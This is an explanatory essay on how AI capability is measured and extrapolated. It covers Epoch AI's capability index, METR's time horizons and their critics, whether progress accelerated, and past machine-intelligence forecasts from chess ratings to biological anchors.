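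In the other test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the remaining 11. A simple average of those 11 explained 77% of the variance in the hidden scores, and three factors explained 81%. Using three factors instead of the average reduced the mean squared error by 0.037 (95% confidence interval 0.019 to 0.055), on a scale where the variance of the scores is 1. This modest improvement suggests that a single number leaves out some useful information. Predictions for the academic and other benchmarks improved about as much with the extra factors, so the missing information was not specific to the economic benchmarks.

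These figures come from ridge regression, which predicts a score from a weighted sum and discourages extreme weights. Elastic net, another linear method, gave nearly the same result. Two methods based on decision trees, which sort models into groups by a series of yes-or-no questions, gave the opposite result, with errors 0.23 and 0.18 higher for three factors than for the average. Zhu gives more weight to the linear methods because they predicted more accurately, and 96 configurations are not many for a decision tree to learn from. That is reasonable, but the plan written before the analysis did not specify a method, so the advantage of several factors is less certain than its confidence interval suggests.

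The two tests can disagree without either being wrong, because parallel analysis retains a second factor only if it accounts for a lot of shared variance, while even a little extra information can improve a prediction. A forecaster can therefore get most of the predictive accuracy from one number, and a few more may help a little.

When Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the other three were still among the 11 predictors. Zhu did not hide all four at once, so the test does not show how well academic scores alone would predict scores on the economic benchmarks, a gap that matters for forecasts of paid work.

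### Prediction within and beyond the tests

Correlated benchmarks are useful for predicting one another. For each of 20 models, Maimon and colleagues used its scores on 12 tasks to estimate its scores on all 44. The mean squared error was about 0.1, compared with about 1 for guessing the average on every task.

Kearns tried something closer to forecasting, by fitting a formula to the lowest 80% of scores on a task and using it to predict the highest 20%. Predictions based on models' results on the other 18 tasks had an average error of 1.16 with factors and 1.47 with principal components, a difference that could easily have been chance. Predictions based on size alone were much less accurate, with an error of 3.56. But the factor-based errors ranged from 0.08 on questions about a table of penguins to 5.88 on working out when a person was free during the day, so a forecaster who relied on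 the average could be badly wrong about a particular ability.

All of these predictions concern abilities that someone had already tested. As with people, factor analysis cannot detect anything that is the same in every model. In the earlier example where B stayed at 5, B's scores do not vary, so researchers would have to leave B out, and the remaining benchmarks could still show a very strong general factor.

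In the case where B rose with A, the two correlate perfectly, so the first component explains 100% of the variance, but the best model still scores only 20 on B after four years. Rescaling every column to an average of zero removes the information about how good the models are and leaves only the differences between them. A strong general factor is therefore compatible with a large weakness that all models share.

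In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found a single general factor in the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks. They then gave some leading models tests adapted from neuropsychology, including one in which the player searches a set of boxes for hidden tokens. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 when it saw the boxes only as an image, and 0.99 when the researchers added a text description of the same situation. People who could consult a record of their earlier moves, as the models could, averaged 0.98. Scores on the new tests correlated positively with scores on the standard benchmarks, so a factor analysis might not have revealed GPT-5's weakness on the image-only version.

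Epoch AI describes two worlds that could produce the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability determines how well a model does at everything, and developers can only raise or lower that ability. In the "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities, and developers work on each of them because customers want them all. Claude's distinctive profile is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on agents that write software did not also make its 2024 and 2025 models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI thinks that developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence, though such training could turn out to improve other abilities too.

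A trend line could keep rising in either world, but in the contingent world developers have to work for every improvement. Epoch AI suggests testing which world we are in with a benchmark of an unusual task that models have not trained on, to see whether its scores follow the general factor. But outsiders do not know what the models saw in training, so they cannot be sure which tasks are unusual.

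## What the units of a capability scale mean

Even if one dimension describes AI models well enough, extrapolating along it requires units that mean the same thing at every point. For example, anyone who says that AI progress has doubled in speed assumes that ten points near the top of the scale represent as much improvement as ten near the bottom. Whether that is true of the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon depends on how researchers construct them.

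### Three kinds of scale

An ordinal scale shows only the order of things. "Cold", "cool", "warm" and "hot" form an ordinal scale, because they do not show how much warmer one day is than another. On an interval scale, equal steps stand for equal differences. Celsius is an interval scale, so a rise from 10°C to 20°C is as large as a rise from 20°C to 30°C. But 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because 0°C is just the freezing point of water. A ratio scale also has a true zero. The Kelvin scale is a ratio scale because it starts from the lowest possible temperature. On it, 10°C is about 283 kelvins and 20°C is about 293, which is about 3.5% higher.

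An ordinal scale is enough to say that a new model is better than an old one. Saying that progress has sped up, or that one release was a larger advance than another, requires an interval scale. Saying that one model is twice as capable as another requires a ratio scale.

The table shows invented scores for the best model in each of four years, along with two other scales that put the models in the same order.

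| Scale | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Final year's gain compared with the earlier yearly average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 2.0 times |
| Score squared | 100 | 400 | 900 | 2,500 | 4.0 times |
| Logarithm of score | 2.30 | 3.00 | 3.40 | 3.91 | 0.9 times |

Progress doubled, quadrupled or slowed slightly in the final year, depending on the scale. Nobody can say which without a reason to prefer one scale over the others.

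Psychologists have had this argument about their own tests. The psychologist Joel Michell objected that psychometrics, the science of mental testing, assumes that abilities are quantities when it should test whether they are. To set IQ scores, for example, test publishers rank people by their results and then assign each rank a position on a bell curve. Someone who scores higher than 84% of people gets an IQ of 115, and someone who scores higher than 98% gets about 130. The 15 points between them come from the shape of the curve, and no one has shown that the step from 115 to 130 is the same amount of intelligence as the step from 85 to 100.

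Lewis applies the same objection to AI in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. Lewis accepts that current measures usually put models in roughly the right order, but denies that they show how far apart the models are.

### How Epoch AI builds its index

Benchmarks soon become saturated, and researchers rarely test old and new models on the same ones. To get round this, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the scores they would have had if every model had taken every benchmark. They assumed that each score follows the formula

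score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

Here *C* is the model's capability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α controls how quickly scores on that benchmark rise as models improve. The function σ turns any number into a proportion between 0 and 1:

σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

On a graph, this makes an S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 1, the other scores are as follows.

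| Capability minus difficulty | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |

Researchers use the formula in reverse to infer a model's capability from its score. A model that scores 88% must be 2 units above the benchmark, and one that scores 27% must be 1 unit below it, so the two models are 3 units apart.

The same reasoning can compare models that have never taken the same test. If the model with 88% also scores 27% on a harder benchmark with the same slope, that benchmark must be 3 units more difficult. If a newer model takes only the harder benchmark and scores 73%, it is 1 unit above that benchmark and 2 units above the first model. A computer does this for all models and benchmarks at once by looking for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the scores.

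In practice the slopes differ a lot. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, while the ARC-AGI puzzles have a slope of 0.21. A model has to gain about 35 points on the index to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but about 13 to do the same on ARC-AGI.

The scores cannot determine where the scale starts or how large its units are. The formula would predict the same scores if someone added 10 to every capability and difficulty, or if they halved every capability and difficulty and doubled every slope. Ho and colleagues fixed both the starting point and the unit size by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5 at about 2.6. Epoch AI now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The index is therefore not a ratio scale, so these figures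 do not mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Epoch AI treats the index as an interval scale. According to its *FAQ*, a single value means nothing by itself, but in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. A steeper trend therefore indicates faster progress. Epoch AI adds that other things people care about may not increase in proportion to the index.

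### Where the equal steps come from

The S-shaped curve determines which gains in score count as equal. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% and a rise from 88% to 95% each count as one unit, although the first is 23 percentage points and the second is seven. If researchers instead assumed that scores rose with capability in a straight line from 0% to 100%, the second rise would count for less than a third of the first.

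Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line, and Lewis points out that it fitted the benchmark scores about equally well, with each version explaining 86–87% of the variance. Enough data can sometimes show which shape fits better. Chess officials used to calculate ratings with a curve based on the normal distribution, but switched to the logistic curve (the one Epoch AI uses) because weak players beat strong ones more often than the old curve implied. AI benchmark scores near 0% and 100% are too noisy for a similar test.

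Lewis does not think the choice of curve matters much for the overall picture. The index correlates at about 0.97 with a ranking of the models, so a graph of the ranks looks much the same. But ranks would be a terrible measure of speed, because progress would appear to accelerate if a company released its next model in 100 small upgrades instead of one large one.

Lewis is more worried that people design benchmarks to distinguish between the models of their time, so the scale changes along with the models it measures. If AI progress slowed down while new benchmarks became more sensitive to small differences, scores could keep rising at the usual rate. Epoch AI's formula can separate the two effects only if every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape, differing only in position and steepness, which Lewis doubts.

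Michell noticed that with this way of measuring, a more decisive test gives less information about distances on the scale, which seems strange. If ten tasks had sharp thresholds, so that any model above a task's threshold always passed and any model below it always failed, the results would rank the models but would not show how far apart the thresholds were. The formula can calculate distances only because success rates rise gradually. Lewis suggests in reply that a gradual rise may carry real information about ability, provided the failures come from the limits of the models' ability and not from badly written questions or other noise.

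Ho and colleagues used the index to estimate that models might have improved twice as much between GPT-4 and GPT-5 as between GPT-3 and GPT-4. This surprised people, many of whom had found the later step less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggested that the many models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made the change less noticeable, or that their own data on the older models was too limited. Lewis argues that the distances result from the assumptions in the formula, so there was little reason to expect them to match people's impressions. Nobody has an independent measure that could settle this.

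Arbitrary choices affect the weights too. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that if someone split a benchmark into two similar halves, the index would in effect count it twice. People also can't use Epoch AI's separate indexes for mathematics and software engineering to tell whether those abilities are improving at different speeds, because the method rescales each index to match the general one, as Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains.

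The numbers are still meaningful. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained an average of 81% of the variance. Capability also explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of METR's time horizon, even though Ho and colleagues had not used human task times to calculate capability.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures difficulty directly, by timing people. The original set had 170 tasks. Of these, 66 are single-step tasks that take people between one and 30 seconds. Another 97, from a collection called HCAST, take between about a minute and 30 hours, and the last seven are AI research problems that take at least eight hours. METR timed people who had relevant expertise but, as *BRIDGE* (2026) notes, no background knowledge of the particular task.

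Each model then attempts the tasks, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

P(success) = σ(α(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is how long the task takes people, and α describes how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which the formula gives a success rate of 50%.

Suppose a model has a horizon of one hour and a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length.

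| Task length | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 77% | 65% | 50% | 35% | 23% |

The same curve reaches 80% at about 12 minutes. If the slope were 1.2, the 50% horizon would be the same, but the 80% horizon would be 27 minutes.

This is the formula behind Epoch AI's index, with log *h* in place of capability and log *t* in place of difficulty. METR's units have an obvious meaning because it knows *t* from its human trials. Minutes have a true zero, and two hours is twice as long as one.

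Toby Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), thought that human time worked as a common measure for very different tasks, and that the strikingly clear trend suggested METR was measuring something real. If an agent fails at a constant rate per minute of a task, as a half-life implies, doubling its horizon means halving that rate. Ord also pointed out that AI struggles with some spatial puzzles that people solve easily, but quickly does other tasks that would take people an extremely long time.

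A single horizon can also reflect several abilities. In the current version of METR's paper, now called *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues attribute the horizon's growth mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, reasoning logically and using tools. The horizon does not show how much each of these has improved.

### Criticisms of METR's graph

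In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis praised METR's tasks, which include writing code to match payments made in different currencies and time zones, a job that takes experts almost 24 hours. But they thought the vertical axis of METR's graph made little sense. The time it takes to count the words in a passage depends almost entirely on its length, while the time it takes to answer a question depends on the subject, the reader's knowledge and much else. METR put GPT-4's horizon at four minutes. Marcus and Davis thought someone could probably choose one reasonable set of such tasks that would put it at 30 seconds, and another that would put it at 20 minutes. They also asked where songwriting would go on the graph, since Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon and Leonard Cohen worked on "Hallelujah" for years.

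Their argument shows that a horizon is specific to the set of tasks used to measure it, but it does not explain why the points fall so close to a straight line when METR tests successive models on the same set. A forecaster can still reasonably expect the next model to continue that line.

Nathan Witkin, writing in Transformer, focused on how METR timed people. METR's staff recruited the participants mainly through their own professional contacts. METR used 286 successful attempts at the 97 HCAST tasks, or about three per task. Participants earned $50–100 an hour plus bonuses for success and speed. Witkin argued that most would still have made more money by working slowly.

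METR's own checks also suggest that the times overstate how long experienced staff would take. On real problems from METR's own software, the engineers who maintain it were 5 to 18 times faster than METR's participants. METR also watched 50 recordings of people doing the tasks. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent a quarter to three-quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

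METR argued in its paper that even if its times were wrong by a factor of ten, the trend still pointed, in under a decade, to AI agents that could do a large share of the software tasks that take people days or weeks. The arithmetic is sound if every time is wrong by the same factor, because the slope of the line would not change. A factor of ten is about 3.3 doublings, so if the times were ten times too long and the doubling time is seven months, each milestone would arrive about 23 months later.

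Witkin answered that the errors are probably not uniform. Expertise may save more time on long tasks than on short ones, so METR may have overestimated the long times more. Suppose the measured horizon rises from 10 minutes to 160 minutes in 28 months, which is one doubling every seven months. If experts would need only 40 minutes for the tasks at the upper end, the horizon has doubled only twice, or once every 14 months. Time spent reading instructions causes the opposite error, because it lengthens short tasks the most. Nobody knows which effect is larger. METR's confidence intervals do not account for this uncertainty, because METR calculates them by resampling the tasks and treats the human times as exact.

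Critics also object to the 50% threshold, because few employers would accept work that is wrong half the time. METR also publishes 80% horizons, which are much shorter but have grown at a similar rate. A statistical reason to prefer the 50% horizon is that an error in the slope affects it less. In the example above, changing the slope more than doubled the 80% horizon but left the 50% horizon the same.

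The tasks have other weaknesses. METR acknowledges that about a third of the HCAST tasks have solutions online, which models may have seen in training. METR also lists several ways its tasks are easier than real work. A computer can score them all, they involve no other agents, and few of them punish a single mistake. When METR rated its tasks for messiness, none of the models in its original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thought this should have been the main result. METR's paper does state that its forecast depends on the results generalising to real software tasks.

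Few tasks are available at the lengths that matter most. According to *How to game the METR plot*, only 14 tasks took people between one and four hours, the range that the leading models reached in 2025. The topics of these tasks were public, so a developer could have trained a model on similar problems, even without meaning to influence the result. Estimates of longer horizons are also very uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein wrote that METR really meant it when it called the measurement extremely noisy. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure.

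Human trials are expensive, and each new benchmark needs its own. *BRIDGE* therefore examines whether researchers could predict human times from AI models' scores. This would make the scale much easier to extend, but it would work only if tasks that are harder for AI also take people longer, and if that relationship holds for new kinds of task.

### Two graphs of the same progress

Lewis argues that the graphs of Epoch AI's capability index and METR's time horizon are essentially the same picture with different vertical axes. Epoch AI's graph is nearly a straight line, which suggests steady progress, while METR's, plotted in ordinary minutes, curves upwards more and more steeply, which suggests an explosion. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon, so a straight line on the first graph is an exponential curve on the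 second.

Two releases of Anthropic's Claude illustrate this. According to Lewis, Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 719 minutes. Epoch AI gives them index scores of 149.97 and 154.98, and GPT-4 a score of 126.19. The table compares the gain from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 with the gain from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5.

| Unit | GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | Second step as a share of the first |
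|---|---|---|---|
| Points on Epoch AI's index | 23.8 | 5.0 | 21% |
| Doublings of the time horizon | 6.2 | 1.3 | 21% |
| Minutes of the time horizon | 289 | 426 | 147% |

The match between the first two rows is partly luck, given how uncertain the horizon of Opus 4.6 is. Lewis finds the third row absurd. If capability increases in proportion to minutes, the upgrade from Opus 4.5 to 4.6, released about ten weeks later, was a greater advance than everything from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5. Any steady exponential has this consequence, because a quantity that doubles every six months always grows as much in the latest six months as in all the time before.

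Readers of METR's best-known chart don't have to treat minutes as the units of capability, since its logarithmic axis gives every doubling the same height. But people who look at it and say that AI capability is growing exponentially are using minutes as the units. If they prefer doublings, they should say that capability is growing steadily. Both descriptions predict the same future horizons, so the difference matters mainly when someone uses the shape of the curve as a reason for alarm or for calm.

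One reason to prefer doublings, according to Lewis, is that the time a person needs may grow exponentially with a task's difficulty. A child who has not memorised the times tables needs several times as long as an adult to multiply 12 by 12, and an adult might need weeks with textbooks to answer an exam question that a doctoral student in mathematics could do quickly. Few people would conclude that the student is thousands of times better at mathematics. Psychologists have also found that people's response times vary roughly in proportion, as if ability divided the time by some factor. On this view, METR's curve is exponential because of how people's times relate to difficulty, and AI may be improving at a steady rate.

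This also means that a task's length depends on who does it. A two-hour task for one group of programmers might take a better group an hour and a worse one four. Lewis admits that the figures can be interpreted differently. People's intuitions might be logarithmic, as their sense of loudness is, and time might be the real measure of ability.

Even doublings may not be equal steps. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. They found that this relationship holds for most task lengths, but tasks between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the reason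 may be the time that METR's participants spent reading instructions. Nguyen and Fithian's method also predicted the results of held-out attempts more accurately than the usual method.

Early thermometers had similar problems. Mercury and alcohol expand slightly differently, so thermometers filled with them gave different readings between their fixed points. Scientists gradually improved their instruments and their theory of heat until they could define temperature independently of either liquid. Lewis thinks AI research could follow the same path but has further to go. It has no fixed points like the freezing and boiling points of water, and some of its measures show linear growth while others show exponential growth. For now, Lewis recommends asking narrower questions, such as how many security flaws AI has found, and considers economic figures the least bad summary of AI's overall progress.

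Lewis also concedes that people can often compare intervals roughly. Most would agree, for example, that the gap in democracy between the United States and North Korea is larger than the gap between Iceland and the United States. Similarly, AI capability is probably closer to Epoch AI's index than to that index raised to the power of 250. Such judgements rule out the most extreme alternative scales, but they cannot establish that progress has become exactly twice as fast.

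### Whether progress sped up in 2024

Ho and colleagues looked for a change in the rate of progress by fitting two straight lines to the best scores and letting a computer choose where they met. The lines met in April 2024, where the slope rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. This was a 1.95-fold increase, just short of the doubling they required to call it an acceleration. When they tried the method on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average, so they recommended using it only alongside other evidence.

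Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier results and checked how well each predicted later ones. It also allowed for progress only seeming faster because companies were releasing models more often. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: Epoch AI's index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and a new index based on mathematics benchmarks. The best predictions came from fitting two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. In data from September 2026, the best reasoning models gained 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, compared with six for the others.

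Lewis accepts that the lines bend but thinks the benchmarks may be partly responsible. Reasoning models appeared in 2024, and so did many new benchmarks for mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning. A general index that includes more tests of what the newest models do best will show them improving faster. Lewis found that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 had slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones.

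METR's tasks might have the same problem. If a model's success rate on a single step rises from 90% to 95%, its success rate on tasks that need 20 such steps in a row rises from 12% to 36%. METR's shortest tasks involve one step and the longer ones involve many, so a model that improves steadily might move slowly through the short tasks and then quickly through the long ones. Fitting one curve to both could make steady progress look like acceleration.

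Lewis found one sign that a single curve fits badly. Opus 4.6 failed a few of the short tasks, and changing those failures to passes lowered its estimated horizon by about a quarter. The extra successes made the fitted curve steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length. A scale on which a model seems less capable because it makes fewer mistakes is clearly flawed, although the effect on the trend could still be small.

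WeirdML, the measure that did not accelerate, fits both explanations. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggested that developers had not trained their models for such conditions, and added that it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models. Lewis pointed out that WeirdML is a single benchmark with a gentle slope, so a change in the mix of tests could not have affected it.

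Lewis calls the argument far from conclusive. The newer benchmarks may be better at distinguishing between models, and the formula may have allowed for this correctly. Older benchmarks may also have gentle slopes only because most of the models tested on them score near the maximum. Lewis did not recalculate the index from only the older or only the newer benchmarks, expecting the remaining data to be too noisy to show a trend either way.

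Nguyen and Fithian's result gives some reason to think the acceleration is real. By Lee's figures, the horizon rose from four minutes with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes with o1 in December 2024, and to three hours with GPT-5 in August 2025. It doubled about every six months in the first period and about every four in the second. But most of the first rise fell in the range where longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. If we discount that rise, early progress looks slower and the later speed-up looks larger. This correction depends on another fitted curve, so someone who shares all of Lewis's doubts will not find it decisive.

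Epoch AI and Lewis agree that the three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers have concentrated their training. Because the measures have so much in common, their agreement is weaker evidence of a general acceleration than agreement among three unrelated measures would be.

### Anthropic's index and the meaning of "twice as fast"

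Equal units matter a good deal to METR's finding about the pace of progress at Anthropic, because the main published evidence for it was the slope of Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on the organisation and its index, Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's method. Its version covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few results connect the public and internal data, so scores on the two indexes are not directly comparable.

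Using more benchmarks should make the index less sensitive to any one of them. But outsiders cannot check whether Anthropic's newer benchmarks favour its newer models, which is the question Lewis raises about the public index. The estimated speed-up also depends on which models the index includes. Zvi Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at the public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one sudden jump with Claude Mythos. Anthropic's unreleased models make that argument hard to defend. Including the most recent of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 times the old pace to 1.9 times.

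Anthropic's safety threshold, two years of progress in one year, depends on units in the same way. Applying it requires estimating how far the old trend would have gone in two years, which means extending a line on some scale. In the invented example at the start, the final year contained two years of progress on the first scale, four on the second and less than one on the third. Anthropic has much less freedom in choosing a scale, since its index resembles one that predicts many benchmark scores well. But its best estimate is so close to two years that even a modest stretching of the units could change whether the company is above or below the threshold.

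## How past extrapolations turned out

Anyone can check whether a forecast made on a scale came true, whatever the scale's units mean. People have been using extrapolation to predict machine intelligence for more than a century, and many of the dates they predicted have passed. People who predicted a measured quantity were often roughly right, though in the past five years they have usually underestimated progress. People who used a measured quantity to predict general intelligence have done worse, and the early ones expected it much too soon.

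### Chess

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first AI programs, suggested in 1958 that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Chess skill was also easy to measure. Ratings are based on wins, draws and losses, so programs and people can share one scale.

Early predictions of when a machine would become world chess champion were too optimistic. In 1958 Simon and Newell predicted that it would happen within ten years. In 1968 the Scottish chess master David Levy bet the AI researchers John McCarthy and Donald Michie that no program would beat him in a match over the next decade, and he won. He lost a match to a program in 1989.

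Chess ratings were a better guide. A program called Mac Hack played at about 1,400 in 1967, and Belle, from Bell Labs, reached about 2,250 in 1983, a gain of roughly 53 points a year. A straight line through those two points reaches 2,800, about the level of the world champion Garry Kasparov, in 1993. IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in May 1997, four years later than the line implied. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had extrapolated the performance of chess programs to predict that a computer would beat the best human players by 2000.

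The hope that a successful chess machine would capture the core of intellect proved wrong. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second on chips designed for chess, and it could do nothing but play chess. Someone who knew in 1985 exactly when Kasparov would lose to a computer would have been no better at predicting when a machine could hold a conversation or summarise a newspaper article.

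According to *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, language models had overtaken people on a reading comprehension benchmark by 2018, when the models were still useless for most tasks. The article adds that someone who studied the rising scores for speech recognition in 2013 could perhaps have predicted the scores of 2015, but could not have guessed that reading comprehension would take off after 2016.

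Chess is weaker evidence against today's forecasts than it first appears, because separate programs played chess and recognised speech, whereas a single language model now takes all the tests behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The chess case still shows that a forecaster can predict a number almost correctly while being entirely wrong about what it means.

### Fractions of the way to human level

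Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, extrapolated from researchers' estimates rather than benchmarks. He asked AI researchers how far their subfields had come towards human-level performance in the past 20 years. They typically answered 5–10%, and most saw no sign of acceleration. Hanson divided 20 years by those fractions and concluded that human-level AI was two to four centuries away. The research group AI Impacts later applied the same method to all the answers Hanson collected between 2012 and 2017 and got 372 years.

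The method's results vary widely depending on who is asked. A larger survey of researchers in 2016 implied 36 years, but the answers of those who had worked in their subfield for at least 20 years implied 142 years.

The arithmetic also works only if progress adds the same amount each year. Suppose someone invests $1 at 10% a year and wants $10 billion. After 217 years the investment is worth $1 billion, which is 10% of the target. Hanson's method would predict a wait of nearly 2,000 more years, but the remaining 90% takes only 24. The investor would get a better forecast by extrapolating the logarithm of the money, which rises by the same amount each year.

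Carl Shulman and Mark Xu argued that AI was in a similar position, because the computing power available for it had grown about a thousandfold in the 20 years the researchers were describing. "Progress at the same rate" therefore assumed that computing power would keep growing that fast. If the economy kept growing and computing kept getting cheaper for 372 years, the largest training run would become about 10^53 times bigger. GPT-3 took about 10^23 operations to train, so a run that much bigger would take about 10^76, far more than all animal brains have performed in the history of evolution. Shulman and Xu thought it absurd that AI should need so much.

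The forecast of 2392 can't be checked yet, but the rate behind it already looks wrong. At 5–10% every 20 years, AI should have covered between 3.5% and 7% of the distance between 2012 and 2026. In that time it went from struggling to name the objects in photographs to finishing programming jobs that take a skilled person more than a day. The researchers had no scale for measuring what fraction of the distance AI had covered, so Hanson was doing exact arithmetic on their impressions.

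### From coal to computing power

A different tradition extrapolates the inputs to a technology. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces it to the American historian Henry Adams. In 1904 Adams noticed that coal output kept doubling and derived a general law of acceleration from this. He later extended the law to thought and predicted that the rate of progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

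Adams's extrapolations for both coal and thought were wrong. He estimated that world coal output doubled about every ten years. At that rate, it would have grown several thousandfold between 1900 and 2024, but it grew roughly twelvefold.

In 1983 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge argued that machines would transform human life beyond recognition, and that we could be more certain of this than of how it would happen. Ten years later, he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within 30 years, a deadline that passed in 2023. According to Fisher and Severini, Kurzweil accepted that each technology grows quickly and then levels off, but thought that the next one always takes over, so progress as a whole stays exponential. This argument protects the forecast from the failure of any single trend, but it also makes it hard to say what would count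 as evidence against the forecast.

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated that matching a human brain would take about 10 trillion operations a second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach this speed by 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. Both arrived early. Supercomputers passed 10 trillion operations a second in the early 2000s, and by the early 2020s a graphics card for video games could do several times as many. Even so, no computer in 2010 had anything like human-level intelligence. Moravec was right about the hardware but had no equally good way to predict when people would learn to program it.

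### Biological anchors

The most detailed forecast in this tradition was a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy and now at METR. Scott Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, calls it the landmark AI forecast of the early 2020s. Cotra reasoned as follows:

1. Estimate how many operations it would take to train AGI. Cotra made several guesses from biology, which she called anchors, and gave each a weight. One came from the computing power of the human brain. Another came from the computation done by all the animal brains in evolutionary history.
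2. Estimate how fast the effective compute for one training run (the number of operations, adjusted for better algorithms) is growing.
3. Calculate when the second quantity reaches the first.

Cotra's median date was in the 2050s. Few forecasters now expect AGI that late unless they think current methods will fail, which was not Cotra's reason.

Alexander traces most of the error to one input. He uses a 2025 review in which John Crox compared the assumptions made by Cotra, and by Tom Davidson in a 2023 update of her model, with what happened between 2020 and 2025. The table shows how much each quantity was multiplied per year. (The first figure in the top row is worked out from the other two in its column.)

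| Quantity | Assumed | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Operations in the largest training runs | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute | 3.6 | 10.7 |

If AGI needs *N* more powers of ten of effective compute, and effective compute is multiplied by *g* each year, the wait in years is

*N* / log₁₀(*g*)

Covering 12 powers of ten, about the distance Alexander mentions, takes 22 years if *g* is 3.6 and 12 years if *g* is 10.7, so counting from 2020, AGI arrives in 2042 or 2032. The full models are more complicated, but their forecasts changed by a similar amount. Davidson's version gave a median of 2043, and it gave 2030 when Crox entered the measured values. Algorithms account for about three-quarters of the mistake on a logarithmic scale.

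Cotra had little evidence about how fast algorithms improve, and admitted that she had spent less time on this than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a study of image recognition by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that the computing power needed to match AlexNet, a well-known program from 2012, had halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 68% a year. Cotra lowered this figure because she suspected that researchers improve faster on a neat benchmark than on the messier problem of building AGI. Alexander reports that later research found the opposite. Algorithms improve slowly on old, easy tasks such as AlexNet's, where people have already made the obvious improvements, and up to ten times faster on the hardest tasks of the day.

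This argument about measured and unmeasured abilities was reasonable, and it resembles the one critics now make against METR's trend, but it moved the forecast in the wrong direction. The argument could still be right about general intelligence, because the later research compared easy benchmarks with hard ones, and both kinds have clear scores.

Eliezer Yudkowsky criticised Cotra's report in a 2021 essay subtitled "The Trick That Never Works". He thought the amount of computation in a brain had little to do with how much a quite different design would need, and pointed to Moravec's forecast for 2010 as an earlier failure of the same approach. He also cited a joke that forecasts of AGI always put it 30 years away, as Cotra's did. According to *Bio Anchors*, a wiki page that quotes Alexander's first review of the dispute, Alexander was most persuaded by Yudkowsky's arguments that nobody should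 use biological anchors at all and that AI advances more through unpredictable changes of method than through gradual improvement. These arguments mostly made the date less certain. Yudkowsky went further and said AGI would come sooner than Cotra thought, because researchers would look for a faster method if the existing one needed 30 years.

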